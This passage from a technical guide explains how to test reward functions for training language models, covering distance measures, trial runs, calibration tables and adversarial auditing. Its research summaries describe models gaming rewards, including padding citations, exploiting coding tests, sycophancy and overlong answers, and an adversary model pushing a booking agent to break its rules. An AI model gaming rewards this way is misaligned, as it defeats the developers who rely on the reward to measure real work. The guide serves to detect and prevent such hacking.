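where γ is the discount factor and the capital letters stand for randomly chosen states and actions. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, opposite rewards a distance of 1, and unrelated rewards a distance of about 0.71. When a language model gives a single answer and nothing follows it, the terms with γ drop out, so the first step only subtracts the average reward for the prompt, much as GRPO does.

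EPIC requires a reference reward that is known to be right, and Gleave and colleagues concede that comparing against one is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". They suggest that designers without one could build several rewards by different methods and trust the largest group that agrees. Such agreement is weaker evidence, since different methods can share a mistake, especially if they learn from the same data.

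Even with a perfect reference, the result depends on which situations the designer samples. Gleave and colleagues showed this with Mirage, a reward they built to defeat the measure. In a maze, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than it does at the real goal.

| Source of the sampled moves | Distance between Mirage and the true reward |
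|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 |

Random exploration rarely reached the false goal, and the expert had no reason to go there. Judged on data from either policy alone, Mirage looked better than two learned rewards that had trained nearly expert agents. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies the opposite problem, that EPIC's first step also tests learned rewards on situations outside their training data, where they are inaccurate.

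Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed STARC (standardised reward comparison), a family of measures with stronger guarantees than EPIC. STARC also ignores differences that cancel out on average, given how the environment responds to each action. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise, it sets upper and lower bounds on the most true reward an optimizer can lose by switching to a policy that the substitute rates at least as highly, so a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and a large distance guarantees a large one. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC lacks these guarantees when the loss is measured relative to the range of possible rewards.

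In small random environments, STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances were harder to estimate in a simulated robot arm. Two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, were estimated to be 0.90 apart on a scale from 0 to 2, probably because sampling noise only increased the estimate. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so a designer could use them to choose between substitute rewards but not to certify one as safe.

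### Weights chosen by trial and error

Many designers instead train a model, look at what it does and adjust the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of the 24 experts surveyed said they had designed their latest reward function this way. This risks fitting the weights to one training algorithm and its settings.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the Hungry-Thirsty game and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the game's real objective. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07). They also compared four training algorithms on 107 reward functions, and the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function produced an average score of 232,055 with one algorithm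 and 107 with another.

They then gave 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward and train an agent. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that an earlier reward did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly low bar for counting someone as overfitted, because one algorithm is enough.

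When food and water were close together, 83% of the submitted rewards favored the right behavior, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Designers should therefore include the hardest cases in their checks, since a reward that is valid in easy cases can be invalid in hard ones.

The main cause was that 83% of participants judged how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which a loop test on paper would have revealed. The agent gains 0.3 for each step it spends there without thirst, but when hungry and thirsty it loses 1 for each step of the walk back from the food.

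Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real task and once to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second version freely and judge the results by the first. Their evidence comes from one small game, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the influence of each weight, so weights tuned with GRPO may well be wrong for an algorithm that skips this step.

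### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a model to answer research questions correctly, briefly and with sources. Its first reward function gives 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.2 for an answer under 200 words, and 0.05 for each citation. The break-even success rate for each of the easy rewards, brevity and citations, is that reward divided by the reward for correctness.

| Component | Reward | Exchange rate | Break-even success rate | Loop test |
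|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | – | – | Passes |
| Short answer | 0.2 | 5 short answers = 1 correct answer | 20% | Passes |
| Citation | 0.05 each | 20 citations = 1 correct answer | 5% per citation | Fails: repeating a citation adds 0.05 |
| Short answer with 3 citations | 0.35 | About 3 such answers = 1 correct answer | 35% | Fails |

If the company wants the model to attempt any question it has a 10% chance of answering, the brevity reward is too large. Three citations together also exceed that threshold, with a break-even rate of 15%, though a single citation looks harmless. A designer should also check combinations, because a model that has to give up both brevity and three citations to work through a question needs a 35% chance of success to break even (last row).

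Next, the company ranks five possible answers from best to worst and calculates what each would earn.

| Answer | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long, two sources | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Correct, short, no sources | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Short admission that the model doesn't know | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, short, three sources | 0.35 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Wrong, long, one source cited 25 times | 1.25 | 0 | −0.11 |
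| **Trajectory Alignment Coefficient** | **−0.20** | **0.60** | **0.95** |

Under the first version, the worst answer earns the most. The second version rewards brevity and sources only when the answer is correct, and counts at most three different sources. This removes the reward for adding sources endlessly and for short guesses, but the brevity bonus is still larger than the bonus for two sources, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a wrong answer. The third version raises the reward for each source to 0.15 and subtracts 0.11 for a wrong answer. With that penalty, an answer that would earn no bonuses is worth attempting at a 10% chance of being correct, and bonuses lower this threshold slightly.

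The third version passes the ranking check almost perfectly, but an indifference point reveals another problem. A long answer without sources that is right 60% of the time earns 0.56 on average, the same as a short answer with three sources that is right only 38% of the time. If the company finds that loss of accuracy too large, it can divide both bonuses by ten, which raises the 38% to 57% without changing the order of the five answers. It still can't predict the effect of training from the totals alone, because GRPO can enlarge even these small bonuses.

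## Checks in trial training runs

Calculations on paper cover only the behaviors a designer thinks to compare. An optimizer may find others, so the remaining checks all involve some training. They appear roughly in order of the resources they require.

### Training on each component alone

The company in the last example could briefly train three copies of its model, one on correctness alone, one on brevity alone and one on citations alone. If a component has an easy exploit, the copy trained on that component will probably find it, and the company will know which component is responsible.

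Li and colleagues use such trials to decide which reward should control a gate. They train each copy for 300 steps with 32 prompts per step. A full run takes 500 steps with 256 prompts per step, so each trial uses 7.5% as many prompts.

They then measure how far each copy has drifted from the starting model. The copy answers 256 new prompts, and the researchers compare the probabilities that the copy and the starting model give each token in its answers. If the copy gave a token a probability of 0.9 and the starting model gave it 0.09, that token counts for ln(0.9/0.09), or 2.3. The average over all tokens is the reverse KL divergence per token. This is the divergence that a KL penalty penalizes, divided by the length of the answers because one copy may write nine tokens and another several hundred.

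| Math trials | Drift, auxiliary reward | Drift, correctness | Ratio | Ratio by forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| 4B, brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 4B, negative answers | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A drift of 3.47 means a typical token was about 32 times as probable under the copy trained on brevity as under the starting model. For the copy trained on correctness, the factor was 1.3. When the models wrote programs, the rewards for speed moved them 12 to 21 times as far as the reward for correctness did.

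The forward KL divergence in the last column uses answers written by the starting model instead of by the trained copy. By this measure, brevity moved the larger model only a fifth as far as correctness did, so a designer relying on it would have trusted the wrong reward.

Suppose training adds a shortcut to 5% of answers and leaves the rest unchanged. The forward divergence averages over the starting model's answers, which almost never use the shortcut, so it measures only that all other answers have become 5% less likely. It is about 0.05, however unusual the shortcut is. The reverse divergence averages over the trained model's answers, which include the shortcut. It is about 0.49 if the starting model takes the shortcut one time in a million, and 0.84 if it does so one time in a billion.

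Low drift does not prove that a reward is safe, because drift measures how unlikely the new behavior was under the starting model, which may already behave badly some of the time. In Li and colleagues' three-action model, a trained copy that always takes one action has a drift of −ln(p), where p is the chance that the starting model takes that action. Training a model that flatters users in half of its answers to flatter them every time therefore produces a drift of only 0.69. Training it to always use a sound method that it starts out using 5% of the time produces a drift of 3.0.

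The test's rate of false alarms is also unknown, because every auxiliary reward in these trials had a shortcut. The measurement seems noisy. The 4B model's two correctness trials appear to have used the same reward but produced drifts of 1.01 and 0.52, so a ratio of about 2 could be chance. A designer should also read a few dozen answers from each copy, which takes minutes and would make nine-token guesses obvious.

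### Logging a longer run

Reward components can also fail one after another when a designer combines them. Li and colleagues rewarded models for correctness, brevity and negative answers together. With a plain sum of the three rewards, the models first exploited the one for brevity and then the one for negative answers, and their accuracy fell to 4 or 5% of what training on correctness alone achieved. To catch this, the designer has to train on the full reward for longer and compare that reward with a held-out measure, a test of the intended objective not used in training.

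Verma trained a search agent on a reward that was a plain sum of five components, one for correct answers and four for good search behavior. At step 500, the reward was rising and the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the reward had reached about 0.50 and 88% of answers appeared grounded in the retrieved text, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the agent's answers became so long that they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

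Verma writes that reward and accuracy separated at step 1,302, but the figures show that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. Either way, a trial that stopped at step 500 would have missed the problem with this reward. The size of the early drop is less certain. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions for each of six benchmarks, and if these accuracy averages did too, the drop is only about 1.7 standard errors.

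Verma recommends logging one line per answer, with the reward from each component, the number of searches, any formatting errors, whether the answer hit the length limit, and the version of the reward code. A designer can then see which component is raising the total reward. If logging every training answer takes too much storage, a sample is enough, but the log should include every answer from the held-out tests.

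A flat reward is harder to interpret. Training may have stalled because the answers within most groups earn the same reward. If rewards still vary within groups, the model may be improving before the score reflects it. This delay was about 50 to 100 steps in Verma's runs, so ten flat steps are a poor reason to stop, though the delay may differ in other training setups.

When no exact test exists, a second judge can provide the held-out measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rewards that a judge model assigns by checking an answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the researchers grade answers to unfamiliar test prompts with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. They track the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. They also track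 the training reward, because a supposed fix might reduce the gap only by slowing training.

A judge that always scores too high by the same amount creates a constant gap, but it can't make one score rise while the other falls. The warning sign is therefore a gap that grows during training. The method can still miss a trick that works on both judges.

Seeing little hacking in a short trial is weak evidence that a longer run will avoid it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They measured whether a model could tell if a solution was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about the gap between the two. These abilities developed before sustained hacking began. A score from direct probes of these abilities forecast when hacking would start and how severe it would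 be, even while visible hacking was still rare. When they changed the evaluator, the models adapted to whichever gap it still rewarded, so a designer who repairs a scorer needs to run the trial again.

How long a trial run must be depends on the fault in the reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several faults. When a model could game coding tests, its true performance collapsed early and abruptly. When the reward favored long answers, true performance peaked early and then declined. When the reward favored sycophancy, true performance tracked the reward for much of the run and diverged only late.

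### The reward calibration table

Researchers test betting odds by grouping horses with similar odds and counting the winners in each group. A designer can test a reward in much the same way, though this is a proposal, not an established practice. The designer collects outputs from a trial run, sorts them into bands by reward, and uses people or a stronger check to evaluate a random sample from each band.

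The share of good outputs should rise from each band to the next. It doesn't have to match a particular success rate in each band, as it would with odds, because a reward is not a forecast. In this invented example, a company judges 1,000 math answers and 500 coding answers.

| Reward | Good math answers | Good coding answers | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 30 of 300 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 12% |
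| 0.25 to 0.50 | 80 of 250 (32%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 35% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 150 of 250 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60% |
| Above 0.75 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 76% |

Only 20% of the coding answers in the top band are good, compared with 60% in the band below. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since 10 good answers out of 50 suggests a true rate between about 11% and 33%. The overall column still rises in every band, which makes the reward look sound, because 80% of the answers in the top band are math. On Polymarket, whether longshots made or lost money similarly depended on how researchers averaged the trades.

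The top reward band matters most because training pushes the model toward it. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that had all earned a reward above 0.85. Their rewards were nearly the same, averaging 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, rated the genuine answers 0.78 on average and the exploits 0.34. Someone who reads the top answers should therefore be able to recognize many of the exploits.

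High-scoring answers may also be mostly exploits. Another set of verified examples from Beigi and colleagues, all with rewards above 0.85, contained 32 genuine answers and 74 exploits for sycophancy, 10 and 109 for length, and 2 and 303 for coding. These counts depend on how the researchers chose the examples, so they don't measure how common exploits are in an ordinary run.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which a designer could also apply to the top band. One test changes the formatting of a model's outputs but keeps the content, and another damages the content. If the score changes a lot with formatting but little with damaged content, recent gains in reward probably come from presentation.

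A calibration table describes only the outputs in the sample. A sample of 1,500 will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million exploit, and stronger selection, such as best-of-n sampling, finds rarer failures. Scoring outputs usually takes far less effort than judging them, so a designer can generate 100,000 answers, score them all and read only the top 100 for each type of task.

### Training an adversary

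A designer can also train a model specifically to find failures that earn a high reward. In Beigi and colleagues' method, a language model called the Hacker competes with a small network called the Auditor, which estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker is trained to maximize

reward + 0.5 · ln(A) − 0.1 · KL

The middle term is close to zero when the Auditor rates the answer as likely genuine and strongly negative when it rates the answer as a likely exploit. The KL term stops the Hacker from producing gibberish.

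The Auditor receives the reward model's internal activations as well as its score. It learns from two sets of examples, genuine and suspicious. The genuine examples are answers that people preferred. The suspicious examples are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual way.

After this contest, the designer trains the real model on the reward multiplied by a power of A. With a power of 2, an answer that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

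| Training | Sycophancy rate | Answer length (tokens) | Gamed coding tasks | Solved coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward training | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers removed much of the damage, even without the Auditor. Adding the Auditor removed more, but the model still gamed coding tasks almost five times as often as before reward training.

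Exploits also spread between tasks. When a Hacker was trained only to game coding tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. But auditors trained on sycophancy or length were only slightly better than chance at recognizing coding exploits, so a designer may need to train a separate auditor for each family of tasks.

The Auditor needs access to a reward model's activations, so it can't check a reward that an ordinary program computes. A designer could still train a Hacker on such a reward and read its outputs. The method can also miss faults in the preference data. If people preferred flattering answers, the Auditor would learn to treat flattery as genuine.

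A model trained as an adversary can also exploit its own scoring. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pose as a customer and make a larger flight-booking agent break its rules. The best trained versions exposed violations of 12 of the agent's 20 rules, compared with 7 for an untrained 30-billion-parameter model. For four of the rules, however, a judge model decided during training whether the agent had broken them, and it agreed with human labels only 39.6% of the time. For a rule about asking customers for confirmation, the number of violations the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 as training continued, but a reliable check confirmed none of them. After the researchers rescored everything with fixed criteria, the best versions had exposed violations of 11 rules, still well ahead of the untrained model.

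A designer therefore has to verify what an adversary finds and count distinct faults instead of total hits. The version of PROBE with the most hits, 1,914 per 100 conversations, exposed violations of fewer rules than versions with 836 and 1,176. A rule may also show no violations because it was rarely tested. More than 90% of the agent's actions were searches, so the adversary seldom tested the rules about bookings.

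### How many answers and runs are enough

Suppose a designer tests a model 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If one test fails, the designer needs 473 tests instead of 299 to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

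Detecting a small advantage takes far more data. On an even-money bet, each result is a gain or loss of 1, so the standard deviation is about 1. The number of bets needed to detect an average profit of Δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real edge of that size (80% power). For an edge of 2%, n is 19,600. Detecting even an edge of 8.5%, the return in Kaunitz and colleagues' real-money trial, would take about 1,085 even-money bets, and they placed 265.

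Verma's version of this formula for comparing two setups doubles the number for each one. The table assumes that the models answer about half the questions correctly and that each model gets a different set.

| What the designer wants to establish | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, after no failures | 299 tests |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, after no failures | 2,995 tests |
| A 2% edge on even-money bets | 19,600 bets |
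| A 5-point difference in accuracy between two trained models | 1,568 questions each |
| A 2-point difference in accuracy between two trained models | 9,800 questions each |
| A 5-point difference between two reward functions | 16 training runs each |
| A 2-point difference between two reward functions | Almost 100 training runs each |

The last two rows assume that results from repeated runs of the same setup vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in Verma's experiments. Asking more test questions can't remove this variation. A designer who trains one model with each reward and asks each model 10,000 questions will learn which model is better, but may not learn which reward is better.

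Small tests can be misleading. One of Verma's search agents got 66.7% right on a trivia benchmark of about 36 questions, but only 55.6% when Verma used 500. With 36 questions, the margin of error is about 16 points either way.

The 1% limit also depends on what the tests cover. Thirty answers to each of ten prompts provide little information about other prompts, so they don't count as 300 independent tests. Even a failure rate just under 1% would produce almost 10,000 failures in a training run that generates a million answers, which is enough for an optimizer to reinforce.

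### Costs, and when to repeat the checks

| Check | Approximate cost | Repeat after changing |
|---|---|---|
| Training on each component alone | 7.5% of a full run's prompts for each component | Model, scoring or task mix |
| Logged trial on the full reward | Up to a full training run, plus held-out tests | Model, weights, scoring, task mix or length of training |
| Calibration table | 50 hours of judging, for 1,500 answers at two minutes each | Any of the above, and at later stages of the same run |
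| Adversary | Two GPUs per run in *PROBE*; eight for about 72 hours in *Adversarial Reward Auditing* | Scoring or task mix, or after repairing a fault |

A designer who changes only the weights can keep the results of single-component trials, which involve no weights, but needs to repeat the trial on the full reward, even if the change is small. A new model also requires new trials, since weights that work for one model can fail for another, as in Li and colleagues' negative-answer experiments. Weights can also fail after harder problems are added to the task mix, because the success rate can drop below the break-even level.

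Old and new results are comparable only if the test has stayed the same. Verma evaluated one search agent twice, with 500 questions per benchmark each time, and got average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. With that many questions, chance can't explain the gap. Verma suspects a difference in the questions, the instructions, the way the script extracted answers, the saved version of the model or the search index, but has not found which. A designer should therefore record the versions of the model, software and test script, and run the old and new models through the same script.
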